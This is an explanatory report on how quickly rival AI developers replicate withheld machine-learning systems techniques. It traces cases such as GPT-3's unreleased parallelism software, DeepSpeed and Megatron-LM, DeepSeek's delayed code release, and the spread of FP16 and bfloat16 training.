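# How fast rivals replicate machine-learning systems techniques that one firm holds back

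## Systems techniques, ways of holding them back, and how the lag is measured

Systems techniques are engineering methods that make training or running a large AI model faster, cheaper, or possible at a larger scale, usually without changing what the model computes. They include ways of splitting one model over thousands of chips, doing its arithmetic with fewer digits, and writing better kernels, the programs that run a single operation on a chip. A firm that invents such a technique may publish it or keep it secret. Firms usually keep techniques secret for profit, but sometimes they do so because people at the firm think AI is advancing too fast to be safe. The secrecy helps only until a rival has an equivalent technique, and the time that takes is called the replication lag.

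### What the chips do

Training a language model means running text through it, measuring how badly it predicted the next word, and adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers that make it up) so that it predicts slightly better. Almost all of this is matrix multiplication. Three things limit how fast a chip gets through it, according to Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *All About Rooflines*: the speed of its arithmetic, the speed at which it can move data, and the size of its memory. For speed, two quotients matter:

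time for arithmetic = operations ÷ operations per second

time for moving data = bytes ÷ bytes per second

If the chip does both at once, a step takes as long as the slower of the two, but if it cannot overlap them at all, the step takes the sum of their times.

An H100, the Nvidia graphics chip (GPU) on which Meta trained its Llama 3 models, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second from its memory. It therefore has to do about 300 operations on every byte it loads to keep its arithmetic units busy. A dot product of two long vectors takes only half an operation per byte. Multiplying a large matrix by a batch of B tokens (words or pieces of words) takes roughly B operations per byte, so a batch of more than about 300 tokens keeps the chip busy.

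Large models must be trained across many chips because they don't fit in one chip's memory. Llama 3's largest version has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and an H100 holds 80. The parameters alone would fill more than ten chips, and training also has to store intermediate results and running averages. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used up to 16,384 chips and split the model in four ways at once. Every split adds traffic between chips, over links much slower than a chip's own memory. In a worked example from Austin and colleagues' chapter of the online book *How to Scale Your Model* (2025), the link between two of Google's chips carries 45 billion bytes a second, compared with 820 billion from memory. The book warns that a chip rated at 500 trillion operations a second can easily deliver only a tenth of that.

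Engineers track the loss with a figure called model FLOPs utilisation (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers). *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines it as the operations per second that go into the model's own computation, divided by the chips' combined peak rate. Meta reached 38 to 43 per cent. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 35 per cent for a model of about a trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives 21 per cent for steady running on 6,144 GPUs and 18 per cent when the slow periods after restarts are included. The chips and models differ too much to rank the engineers by these numbers, but even well-funded developers leave more than half of the arithmetic capacity they have paid for unused.

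Utilisation also leaves out lost time. Reflection tracked this separately as what it calls goodput, the share of the run's duration spent on steps it kept. Goodput was 77 per cent over 21.9 days and rose to 92 per cent in the last stretch, after a batch of software fixes. Multiplying the 18 per cent utilisation by the 77 per cent goodput gives about 14 per cent of peak for the whole run, though the lost time includes 1.7 days when the cluster did other work.

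### Putting a size on a technique

A technique that raises utilisation from 20 to 40 per cent has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls such a factor a "compute multiplier" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025). With a multiplier of 2, a developer can get a result for $5 million that used to cost $10 million. His definition covers changes to the model as well as better ways of running it on the hardware. He writes that common multipliers are about 1.2, with an occasional 2 and a rare 10, and that every company building the most capable models of the day regularly finds many of them.

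*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the multiplier of a new training method A′ over an old method A as the number f(C) such that A′ with computing power C/f(C) does as well as A with C. The multiplier depends on C because some improvements help more at large scale than at small. The multipliers of separate changes cannot simply be multiplied together. For one set of changes, the product was 21.7, but the combined changes gave a gain of only 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues tested changes to the model and the training recipe on small models, so the size of that shortfall does not carry over to systems work. But multiplying can also overstate the combined gain from systems techniques, because two techniques that remove the same delay cannot remove it twice.

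The hardware also limits how much systems techniques can increase speed. According to Austin and colleagues, an H100 reaches at most 80 to 85 per cent of its rated peak in practice. Meta reached 41 per cent on 16,384 chips, so better scheduling alone could at most have doubled its speed. Larger gains require raising the peak, as lower-precision arithmetic does, or reducing the amount of computation.

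### What a firm can hold back, and how

A developer's other secrets include the model's architecture (which operations it performs, and in what order), the data it learns from, and its trained weights (the parameter values that training produces). Somebody who copies the weights can run the model and infer most of its architecture, but learns little about how the developer kept sixteen thousand chips busy. These categories overlap somewhat. Grouped-query attention counts as architecture, yet much of its appeal is that the chips have less data to store and move. Low-precision arithmetic counts as a systems technique, though it slightly changes the results of the model's calculations.

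A firm can withhold a technique in four ways. It can decline to build it, which leaves nothing to leak but forgoes the benefit. It can build it and use it privately. It can publish it after months or years of private use. Or it can publish a paper without the code, which reveals the idea but leaves rivals to do the engineering. The first two are true withholding. The last two are partial, and a firm can combine them by publishing a late paper without code. Publishing a paper promptly with working code is open release.

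A firm that keeps a technique for private use can protect it as a trade secret. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes trade secrecy as the default protection for algorithms and source code. The information must not be generally known, it must have economic value for that reason, and its holder must take reasonable precautions to keep it secret. The law was written for commerce, but a firm can use the same means for unilateral restraint, which is withholding a technique out of concern for safety with no agreement that binds anyone else. A rival's engineers need as long to work out a missing technique whatever the motive for hiding it, so commercial secrecy can serve as evidence about restraint.

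### Four dates and three lags

Three lags separate four dates in the history of a withheld technique: its first private use, its disclosure, the first working version built outside the firm, and its routine use by rival developers.

| Lag | Runs from | Runs to |
|---|---|---|
| Rediscovery lag | first private use | an equivalent found elsewhere, without disclosure |
| Reimplementation lag | disclosure of the idea | a working version built by outsiders |
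| Adoption lag | a working public version | routine use by rival developers |

Suppose a firm starts training with a new way of splitting models in month 0 and publishes a paper without code in month 10. A university group posts a working version in month 14, and rival developers use it routinely by month 20. The reimplementation lag is four months and the adoption lag is six. The total lag from the firm's first private use to routine use elsewhere is twenty months, half of which is the firm's delay in publishing.

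If one rival had built an equivalent in month 8 and told nobody, the rediscovery lag would be eight months, and the last two months of secrecy would have achieved nothing against that rival. An outsider with only the public dates would conclude that rediscovery takes more than ten months.

Releasing code with the paper removes most of the lag, because rivals don't have to wait for a reimplementation and only the adoption lag remains. A technique that nobody builds has no first private use, so its effect on rivals depends on what would otherwise have happened. The delay formula in a later section covers that case.

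### How much hardware the inventing takes

A rival can rediscover a technique only if it has the means to test it. The best evidence on those means comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which examines whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting chips. Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations in pretraining (the long first stage of training, on general text) that went into Llama 3, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, or the earlier models on which those two built. He chose innovations that developers had implemented, regardless of how often other researchers cited them. He used each innovation's original paper to estimate the total operations spent on its experiments and the capacity of the hardware in operations per second. All 36 were published, so they are not direct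 evidence about techniques that firms keep secret.

Nine of the 36 techniques needed a negligible number of operations. Eight of those are more efficient ways of doing mathematically identical work, and the ninth is SentencePiece, a tool for cutting text into tokens. A technique that leaves the mathematics unchanged takes little compute to check because engineers don't have to test whether the model still learns. They can run the old and new versions on the same input for a few passes and compare the outputs and running times. A new activation function changes what the model computes, so engineers have to train models with it to find out whether it helps.

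Mathematically identical computations can give slightly different results because chips round numbers, and the order of additions affects the rounding. Meta's engineers found and fixed several numerical faults in Llama 3 by comparing the training error under different ways of splitting the model. Checking for such faults still takes much less work than a full training run.

Barnett's main finding is that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. His table gives a hardware figure for 23 of the 36, and nine of those exceed eight H100s. All nine are systems techniques. Eight split or share a model's data among chips, and one trains in 8-bit arithmetic. None of the new architectures, tokenisers or optimisers with a hardware figure comes near the cap. The largest entry, a 2021 method from Nvidia and others for combining several kinds of parallelism, used the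 equivalent of about 480 H100s. FlashAttention, a fast attention kernel, used fewer than three. The overall finding therefore obscures a difference within systems work, where a small group can invent kernels but the published work on parallelism mostly came from people with a cluster.

The problems that parallelism has to solve appear only when there are many chips. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta's run stopped 466 times, and a single slow chip could hold up thousands of others. Zhai and colleagues found that in about 2.9 per cent of training steps, work was spread so unevenly across the chips that some risked running out of memory. In their test on 512 GPUs, each out-of-memory failure required a restart of 284 seconds, sixteen times as long as a normal step. Simulation is of limited help. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a mathematical model of training clusters, reproduces the Llama 3 run using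 an efficiency factor of 0.42 to account for slow chips, uneven loads, overheating and other effects that its communication model does not represent.

The catalogue's figures may be too low or too high. Barnett counted only the experiments that reached the final paper, so invention took more compute than the figures show once failures are included. But the researchers would probably have managed with smaller tests if they had had fewer chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, discusses Barnett's result and adds that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at scale, so somebody eventually has to run the large test. For techniques that don't change the mathematics, this objection is much weaker when applied to the quality of the model, but it still applies fully to speed and reliability on a big cluster.

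Lack of hardware keeps universities and small companies from rediscovering parallelism methods. It probably does little to hold up other frontier developers, the rivals who matter most to a frontier firm, because a developer that trains on ten thousand chips can spare 480 for a test.

### Secrets that leave no date

The rediscovery lag matters most for restraint and is the hardest to observe. A secret that never came out has no disclosure date and usually no known date of first use. Historians can study only techniques that somebody eventually published, leaked or described in an interview. This leaves out the secrets that firms have kept successfully, so secrets look shorter-lived than they are. Silent rediscovery, as in the invented example, makes them look longer-lived.

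Nobody outside the firms can tell how much is missing, but it is probably more than a little. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that firms increasingly leave algorithmic insights unpublished for commercial reasons, and Barnett's catalogue omits closed models. Amodei's essay shows how this can distort the record. DeepSeek had just published its efficiency methods, and he expected American firms to apply them soon, "to the extent that US labs haven't already discovered them". He did not say which they had. For any method that an American firm already had, the public record would wrongly show DeepSeek as the inventor and the American firm as the imitator. Some statistical methods can handle dates that are missing in this way, and they are discussed after the cases.

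## Model parallelism and the training software that GPT-3's makers kept private

Several dates are known for the software used to train GPT-3, which is unusual for a secret that held. OpenAI withheld only part of the technique. In May 2020 it presented the language model in a paper that named the method of splitting it over many chips but did not explain the software, and it did not release the code. Google, Nvidia and Microsoft had already described most of the component methods openly, but rivals lacked a tested way to combine them on a model that large.

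### What has to fit in memory

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters. According to Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, that was ten times as many as any earlier model that used all its parameters on every token. At two bytes each they take up 350 GB. Training needs much more, because the chips also store a gradient for every parameter (how the error would change if that parameter changed) and the records of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates. The usual optimizer, Adam, keeps a running average of each gradient and another of its square. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, added up the bytes:

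| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| parameter, 16-bit | 2 |
| gradient, 16-bit | 2 |
| second copy of the parameter, 32-bit | 4 |
| running average of the gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| running average of the squared gradient, 32-bit | 4 |
| total | 16 |

Training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights because many updates are too small to register in a 16-bit number. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the same count of 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters need 2.8 TB. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Nvidia's V100, which had at most 32 GB of memory, so these values alone would fill 88 chips.

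Training also needs memory for the intermediate results of the calculation, called activations. For a model of only 1.5 billion parameters working on 32 passages at once, Rajbhandari and colleagues put this at about 60 GB. Discarding most of the activations and recomputing them when needed cuts that to about 8 GB but requires a third more computing.

OpenAI may have needed less than 2.8 TB. The list of contributions in Brown and colleagues' paper credits Prafulla Dhariwal with memory optimisations for "fully half-precision training", which suggests that some of the 32-bit values were kept in 16 bits. If the parameter, the gradient and both averages took two bytes each, with no second copy of the parameter, the total would be 1.4 TB, which would need 44 chips. The paper doesn't explain how the optimisations worked or whether they saved that much memory.

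### Ways of splitting the work

In data parallelism, every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips then average their gradients using an all-reduce, which adds up the values from all the chips and gives each chip the result, so the copies stay identical. One all-reduce per batch is practical, but a complete copy has to fit on each chip, and Rajbhandari and colleagues report that a 32 GB chip runs out of memory at about 1.4 billion parameters. The batch size also limits the number of copies. GPT-3's batch of 3.2 million tokens came to about 1,560 passages of 2,048 tokens, so no more than that many copies could have shared it. A bigger batch allows more copies, but past a certain size the model learns less from each token.

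Tensor parallelism cuts up individual matrix multiplications. Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues (2019), in *Megatron-LM*, worked out at Nvidia how to do this with few exchanges in a transformer, the architecture of GPT-3 and most later language models. Part of every transformer layer is a feed-forward block. It multiplies its input X by a matrix A, applies a fixed function f to every number in the result, and multiplies by another matrix B:

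Y = f(XA)

Z = YB

Suppose two chips share the block. One takes the left half of A's columns and the other takes the right half, so each computes half the columns of XA in full. Because f acts on each number separately, each chip can apply it to its own half without exchanging data. Each chip then multiplies its half of Y by the matching rows of B, and a single all-reduce adds the two results to give Z. If A were split by rows instead, each chip would hold only a partial sum of XA, and since f of a sum is not the sum of the f's, the chips would need an extra exchange before applying f. The rest of the layer, called attention, already consists of separate "heads" that can go to different chips.

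This scheme needs two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so a model of its shape would need 384 for each portion of the batch. This much communication is tolerable inside one server, where fast links join eight or sixteen chips. Shoeybi and colleagues trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters on 512 V100s, with each copy of the model split across eight chips, and each chip ran at up to 76 per cent of the speed of a V100 working alone. The method becomes very inefficient when a model is split between servers. When Rajbhandari and colleagues used Megatron-LM to spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two servers, the chips ran at less than 5 per cent of their peak speed.

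Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a run of consecutive layers, called a stage. Only the values at the boundary between stages have to travel, and slow links can carry those. The trouble is idle time, since the last stage has nothing to do until the first ones have finished. With p stages and an undivided batch, each chip would be idle for 1 − 1/p of the time, as *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) points out, which is 87.5 per cent for eight stages. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018), in *GPipe*, reduced this at Google by cutting the batch into m micro-batches that follow one another through the stages. Each chip then waits for p − 1 micro-batch steps while the pipeline fills and drains, and works for m steps:

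idle time ÷ working time = (p − 1) ÷ m

With p = 8 stages and m = 32 micro-batches, the ratio of idle time to computing time is 7/32, or about 22 per cent. Huang and colleagues divide idle time by total time instead, (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1), which gives 18 per cent for the same pipeline. In their tests the idle time was almost negligible once there were at least four micro-batches per stage, partly because chips could do some of their recomputing while waiting.

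More micro-batches mean less idle time, but in GPipe's schedule every chip must keep activations for all of them until the backward pass begins. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, used an existing schedule in which chips alternate forward and backward steps, so a chip in the example above stores activations for at most eight micro-batches instead of 32. They also gave each chip several shorter runs of layers, such as layers 1, 2, 9 and 10 instead of 1 to 4. With v runs per chip, the idle ratio falls to (p − 1) ÷ (vm), or 11 per cent for v = 2, but traffic between stages grows by a factor of v.

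ZeRO starts from the waste in data parallelism, where a thousand chips may store a thousand identical copies of the optimizer's records. Rajbhandari and colleagues, at Microsoft, divided those records among the chips, then the gradients, and finally the parameters themselves. For GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 1,024 chips, their accounting gives these figures:

| Version | Divided among the chips | Memory per chip |
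|---|---|---|
| ordinary data parallelism | nothing | 2,800 GB |
| ZeRO-1 | optimizer records | 702 GB |
| ZeRO-2 | optimizer records, gradients | 352 GB |
| ZeRO-3 | optimizer records, gradients, parameters | 2.7 GB |

ZeRO-1 and ZeRO-2 add no traffic, but on a model this size they work only when combined with tensor or pipeline parallelism, because every chip would otherwise have to hold all the parameters. ZeRO-3 avoids that problem, but its chips have to fetch parameters from one another just before using them, which raises traffic by half.

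Large training runs combine several of these methods, and the number of chips is the product of the tensor, pipeline and data-parallel sizes. Narayanan and colleagues recommend tensor parallelism inside each server, pipeline parallelism between servers until the model fits, and data parallelism for the remaining chips. Their largest test ran a trillion-parameter model on 8 × 64 × 6 = 3,072 of Nvidia's A100 chips, the successors to the V100. A poor choice of tensor and pipeline sizes could halve the speed, even with fast links.

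### What OpenAI described and what it left out

Brown and colleagues explain in a couple of sentences how they split GPT-3 across GPUs. They used "model parallelism within each matrix multiply and model parallelism across the layers", now called tensor parallelism and some form of pipeline parallelism. They laid the model out to limit traffic between servers and trained it on part of a V100 cluster that Microsoft provided.

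The GPT-3 paper's two-sentence description of its training setup is enough for an engineer to know which family of methods to try. It leaves out the number of chips, the size of each split, the micro-batches, the schedule and the utilisation, choices that Narayanan and colleagues later found could make a twofold difference. The contributions list credits Rewon Child and Mark Chen with an early version of the parallel strategy, Scott Gray with fast kernels, and six other people with tuning OpenAI's clusters to run the largest models. OpenAI released none of that software with the paper.

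OpenAI shared other details much more openly, and the GPT-3 paper lists the number of layers, the batch size, the learning rate and the mix of training data. Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traces how GPT-3 and eight similar models spread. Cottier estimates that publishing such settings saves a replicator about 8 per cent of its total computing cost, with a 90 per cent interval of 1 to 20 per cent.

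### How long outsiders waited for an equivalent

GPipe and Megatron-LM were released openly before GPT-3. The ZeRO paper appeared in October 2019, but Microsoft withheld the code for a few months. It released code for ZeRO-1 in February 2020, in a library called DeepSpeed, and for ZeRO-2 on 19 May, the day it published *ZeRO-2 & DeepSpeed* (2020). The code that combined data, tensor and pipeline parallelism came out on 10 September 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft AI tool enables ‘extremely large’ models with a trillion parameters* (2020).

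| Date | Public release | Months from GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | GPipe (Google): pipeline parallelism, with code | −18 |
| September 2019 | Megatron-LM (Nvidia): tensor parallelism, with code | −8 |
| October 2019 | ZeRO (Microsoft): paper before code | −7 |
| May 2020 | ZeRO-2 code, for models of up to 170 billion parameters | 0 |
| September 2020 | DeepSpeed code combining all three kinds of parallelism | about 3½ |
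| April 2021 | Narayanan and colleagues' extension of Megatron-LM, with code | 11 |

Which row counts as the equivalent depends on what one thinks was missing. ZeRO-2 could already run a model of nearly GPT-3's size, and Microsoft reached 30 per cent of peak with 100 billion parameters on 400 V100s. If the standard is being able to run a model of nearly that size, the reimplementation lag was zero. However, Microsoft was not a clear outsider, because it was supplying OpenAI's cluster and its engineers may have known what OpenAI needed. It also relied on tensor parallelism and ZeRO, without the pipeline parallelism that OpenAI used.

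September 2020 is the better date for the arrival of free software that could train a model of GPT-3's size. Microsoft's *DeepSpeed* describes a test on 800 V100s with a model of 180 billion parameters and GPT-3's general shape. Configurations that used only two kinds of parallelism were slow or did not fit in memory, while the best that used all three ran at 49 trillion operations a second per chip. Microsoft calls this over 40 per cent of peak, but its May post gave 38 trillion as 30 per cent, which would put 49 trillion nearer 39 per cent. Brown and colleagues put GPT-3's training at 3.14 × 10²³ operations. At Microsoft's speed, 800 V100s would need about 93 days for that, or about four months if the 49 trillion includes recomputed activations. So from that autumn, anybody with 800 V100s and the skill to keep them running could have trained a model that large.

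Narayanan and colleagues, at Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft, then improved on it. They reached 140 trillion operations a second per A100 on a model of GPT-3's size, 45 per cent of peak, and estimated that 1,024 chips would train the model in 34 days. Their trillion-parameter model reached 52 per cent of peak. These figures include recomputation, which makes up a quarter of the operations counted, while Meta's 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3 does not. Without recomputation, they come to about 34 and 39 per cent. OpenAI did not publish its utilisation, so it cannot be compared with either.

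Narayanan and colleagues also compared their combination of techniques with ZeRO-3 alone, on a model of GPT-3's size with the total batch held fixed. On 384 A100s, their method needed 84 days of training and ZeRO-3 needed 90. On 1,536, their method needed 23 days and ZeRO-3 needed 74, because traffic between servers cancelled most of the benefit of the extra chips. In the previous section's terms, the compute multiplier was about 1.1 on the small cluster and 3.2 on the large one. ZeRO-3 would have done better with some tensor parallelism added, so 3.2 overstates the advantage over the best alternative. Still, the technique mattered far more to anyone training at the frontier than to a group with a few hundred chips.

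These lags run from the date of OpenAI's paper, but OpenAI had been using its software privately before then. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI published about four months later than it could have, partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Adding those months puts DeepSpeed's combined code at least seven and a half months behind OpenAI's private use, and Narayanan and colleagues' version at least fifteen. The true figures are higher, because OpenAI needed the software to train the model before it could publish.

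### What the missing code cost EleutherAI and Meta

A group that has the training software still needs much more to produce the model. Rethink Priorities knew of two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3. Meta succeeded with OPT-175B, which it published in May 2022, 23 months after OpenAI's paper. EleutherAI, a collective of mostly part-time volunteers, ended with GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model with 20 billion parameters, in February 2022.

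Cottier estimated how much sooner EleutherAI and Meta would have finished if OpenAI had published its training code. His estimate for EleutherAI was two months, with a 90 per cent interval of one to six months. The group had started its code repository in December 2020 and worked on it regularly for more than a year. He reasoned that OpenAI's code would have saved a good part of that work, though EleutherAI would still have had to adapt it to its own hardware. For Meta he estimated two weeks, with an interval of one to six weeks, because the project was short and Meta had experienced engineers. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, informed by interviews and project records, and they cannot be tested directly.

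Taken at face value, Cottier's estimates suggest that the missing code explains very little of Meta's 23 months. Two weeks is 2 per cent of that time, and six weeks is 6 per cent. Cottier also estimates that the project took 78 days and that about four months passed between the end of training and the paper. That leaves more than sixteen months before Meta began, and the combined DeepSpeed code was public for most of that time.

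Rethink Priorities names the cost of computing as the main obstacle for those who built models like GPT-3, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right experience. Its figures for the two models are:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, with experiments | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
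| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

The brackets are 90 per cent intervals. Much of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run came from the A100, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100, so waiting made replication far cheaper regardless of changes in the software. But it is hard to believe that a company of Meta's size lacked $12 million or the engineers. Its priorities more likely explain the delay. The same study finds that DeepMind and Google already had the engineering and the chips, and were slowed mainly by not seeing how useful such a model would be. DeepMind took seven months, using its own software, to produce a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, which it had by December 2020.

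EleutherAI was limited more by computing power than by software. CoreWeave, a cloud company, lent it chips for free, and training the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B took about 30 per cent of the computing used for GPT-3. EleutherAI's software, built on Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, worked well. It reached 117 trillion operations a second per A100, or 38 per cent of peak, not far below what Narayanan and colleagues achieved. Sid Black, who did most of the work, told Cottier that the two tools were frustrating and slow to extend, but that he was glad to have them. With perfect code from the first day, EleutherAI would have finished GPT-NeoX-20B sooner, but it would still have lacked the chips for a 175-billion-parameter model.

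The effects of private software and scarce expertise are hard to separate, because an experienced team can write software it cannot download, and a good public library lets a less experienced team attempt a large run. Some of the delay that Cottier attributes to scarce expertise is therefore a delay in getting software to work. He also expects skill to substitute for money. By his estimate, only the top three to seven laboratories could have replicated GPT-3 with a total computing budget of about $2 million. With $10 million, four people with two years of experience between them might have managed it, because they could afford failed runs and lower hardware utilisation.

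The estimates of two months and two weeks also assume that other firms published their code, as they did. Megatron-LM was free to download, and it was used to build GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT-175B and at least two other models from outside Nvidia that were as large as GPT-3 or larger. If Nvidia and Microsoft had also kept their code private, EleutherAI would have had to write far more from scratch. Cottier does not estimate that case. His figures measure the effect of OpenAI's withholding while other capable firms were publishing, which is the situation a firm should expect if it holds back unilaterally.

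The effect on frontier developers was probably even smaller. Cottier was 90 per cent confident that the belated release of training code for models such as OPT-175B would speed up top developers' next models by no more than a month, because they already had private equivalents. He made an exception for code with a large efficiency gain that was new to them.

### Expert parallelism and later disclosures

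Many newer models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. This lets the model have many parameters while using only a fraction of them at a time. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token.

Mixture-of-experts models allow another kind of split, expert parallelism, in which different chips hold different experts. At each layer with experts, the chips send every token's values to the chips holding its chosen experts, which send the results back. Unlike the traffic in tensor parallelism, this traffic depends on the text, so a popular expert can overload its chip while others sit idle. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* treats the volume of such traffic as modest, but DeepSeek found that on its cluster the exchanges between servers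 took about as long as the computing. Its engineers split the model into 16 pipeline stages, spread each layer's experts over 64 chips, and added ZeRO-1, but did not use tensor parallelism during training. To reduce the time chips spent waiting for the exchanges, they wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which computes on one micro-batch while the chips send data for another.

DeepSeek described all this, along with its 8-bit training, in the model's technical report. For the first two months it did not release the training software, a partial withholding like OpenAI's. In the last week of February 2025 it published the code for DualPipe, for a tool that evens out the load on the experts, and for DeepEP, the library that carries tokens to the experts and back. It left out HAI-LLM, the framework that ties the parts together. Rivals no longer had to reimplement the hardest-to-tune components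 from a description, but they still had to fit them into their own systems.

Some developers have continued to publish figures of the kind OpenAI left out in 2020, as Reflection and Zhai et al. did in 2026 with their cluster sizes and utilisation. A rival can learn from such figures what speed is attainable on a given number of chips, but it still has to write the software. OpenAI disclosed even less about GPT-4, which it released in March 2023 without describing the hardware or the training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders could only rediscover the techniques in GPT-4's training system, whereas for GPT-3 they at least had a named approach to reimplement.

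## Low-precision training and the part played by chip makers

Low-precision arithmetic mostly comes with the chip, whereas developers have to write or borrow the software that splits a model over thousands of chips. The chip maker builds circuits for a shorter number format, works out how to train with it, and teaches the method to its customers. Most of the cases in this section are therefore open releases, and the few instances of secrecy were brief or incomplete.

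### What fewer bits save and what they lose

Computers store fractions in a kind of scientific notation, with a sign, an exponent (the power of two) and a mantissa (the digits). Halving the number of bits halves the memory a number takes up and the time needed to move it. *BFloat16* (Wang and Kanwar, 2019) explains that a multiplier's area grows with the square of the mantissa's width. A shorter mantissa therefore lets a designer fit many more multipliers on the same piece of silicon.

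The exponent bits set the range of a format and the mantissa bits set its precision:

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32-bit) | 8 | 23 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | below 10⁻³⁷ |
| FP16 (16-bit) | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 2⁻²⁴, or 0.00000006 |
| bfloat16 (16-bit) | 8 | 7 | about 3 × 10³⁸ | below 10⁻³⁷ |
| E5M2 (8-bit) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 2⁻¹⁶, or 0.000015 |
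| E4M3 (8-bit) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 2⁻⁹, or 0.002 |
| E2M1 (4-bit) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0.5 |

A value that is too small for its format rounds to zero, and one that is too large overflows, usually to infinity. Training is prone to the first problem because most gradients are tiny.

### Sixteen bits and loss scaling

Until 2017 developers normally trained models in FP32. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, October 2017) showed how to do most of the computation in FP16 without losing accuracy. The researchers, who worked at Nvidia and the Chinese internet company Baidu, published the whole method in the same year that Nvidia brought out the V100, its first chip with special circuits for FP16 matrix multiplication.

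Narang and colleagues' method keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32. At each step, the software updates this copy and makes a fresh FP16 copy from it for the next step. Suppose a weight is 0.5 and the update is 0.0001. Near 0.5, neighbouring FP16 numbers are at least 0.00024 apart, so the sum rounds back to 0.5, however many times the optimizer repeats the update. In FP32, ten such updates bring the weight to 0.501. When the researchers left out the master copy, a Mandarin speech recogniser lost 80 per cent of its accuracy relative to the FP32 version.

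The master copy cannot help a gradient that has already become zero. For that they used loss scaling, which is easiest to see by following one gradient of 2⁻²⁶, about 0.000000015:

1. FP16 has no number that small, so the gradient rounds to zero and the weight learns nothing.
2. The software therefore multiplies the loss (the measure of error) by 8 before it computes any gradients. Gradients are proportional to the loss, so this one comes out as 2⁻²³, which FP16 can hold.
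3. After the backward pass the software converts the gradient to FP32 and divides it by 8, which restores 2⁻²⁶.
4. The optimizer uses that value to update the master copy.

If the scale is too large, at least one gradient exceeds 65,504 and becomes infinite. The software can detect this, skip the update and go on to the next batch.

One image-recognition network failed to train in FP16 without scaling. With a scaling factor of 8, it scored 77.1 per cent, against 76.9 in FP32. Narang and colleagues also had the chip add up products in FP32, and across their tests accuracy matched or slightly exceeded that of the FP32 runs. Single operations ran two to six times as fast, but they reported no speedup figure for whole training runs because the software was at an early stage. Their largest model had 215 million parameters. By 2020 OpenAI was using half precision for GPT-3, a model about 800 times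 larger.

### bfloat16, from Google's chips to Nvidia's

Google designed its own chips for neural networks, called TPUs. The first version that could train models dates from about 2017, according to a slide presentation by Norrie, Patil and colleagues (2020). Google's researchers devised the bfloat16 number format for these chips. It keeps all eight exponent bits of FP32, so a gradient of 2⁻²⁶ fits without scaling. But it cuts the mantissa to seven bits, which leaves wider gaps between numbers. Near 1, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, compared with 0.001 for FP16, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

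Wang and Kanwar, who worked on TPUs at Google, write that neural networks are far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to that of the mantissa, and that bfloat16 works as well as FP32 across a wide range of models. A bfloat16 multiplier takes up about half the area of an FP16 multiplier. Converting Google's reference models to mixed precision made them 4 to 47 per cent faster, with a mean of 13.9 per cent. TPUs already multiplied in bfloat16 before the conversion, so this gain comes mainly from storing and moving shorter numbers and excludes the benefit of smaller multipliers.

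Google kept bfloat16 to itself for a year or so at most. By April 2018 it was recommending the format to customers who rented its TPUs, and Intel promised to support it a month later, according to the references in the encyclopedia entry *bfloat16 floating-point format*. The references in Higham's *what is bfloat16 arithmetic* (2020) trace the format from Intel's formal definition in 2018 through Arm's documentation in 2019 to Nvidia's A100 in 2020. Anyone could copy the format from a one-line description, but Nvidia's customers didn't get a chip that ran it until about three years after Google first used it.

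Labs without TPUs lost little by waiting for bfloat16, because they could already train in FP16 with loss scaling, which was less convenient and somewhat less stable. DeepMind, which had access to TPUs, trained its 280-billion-parameter Gopher in bfloat16 in 2020.

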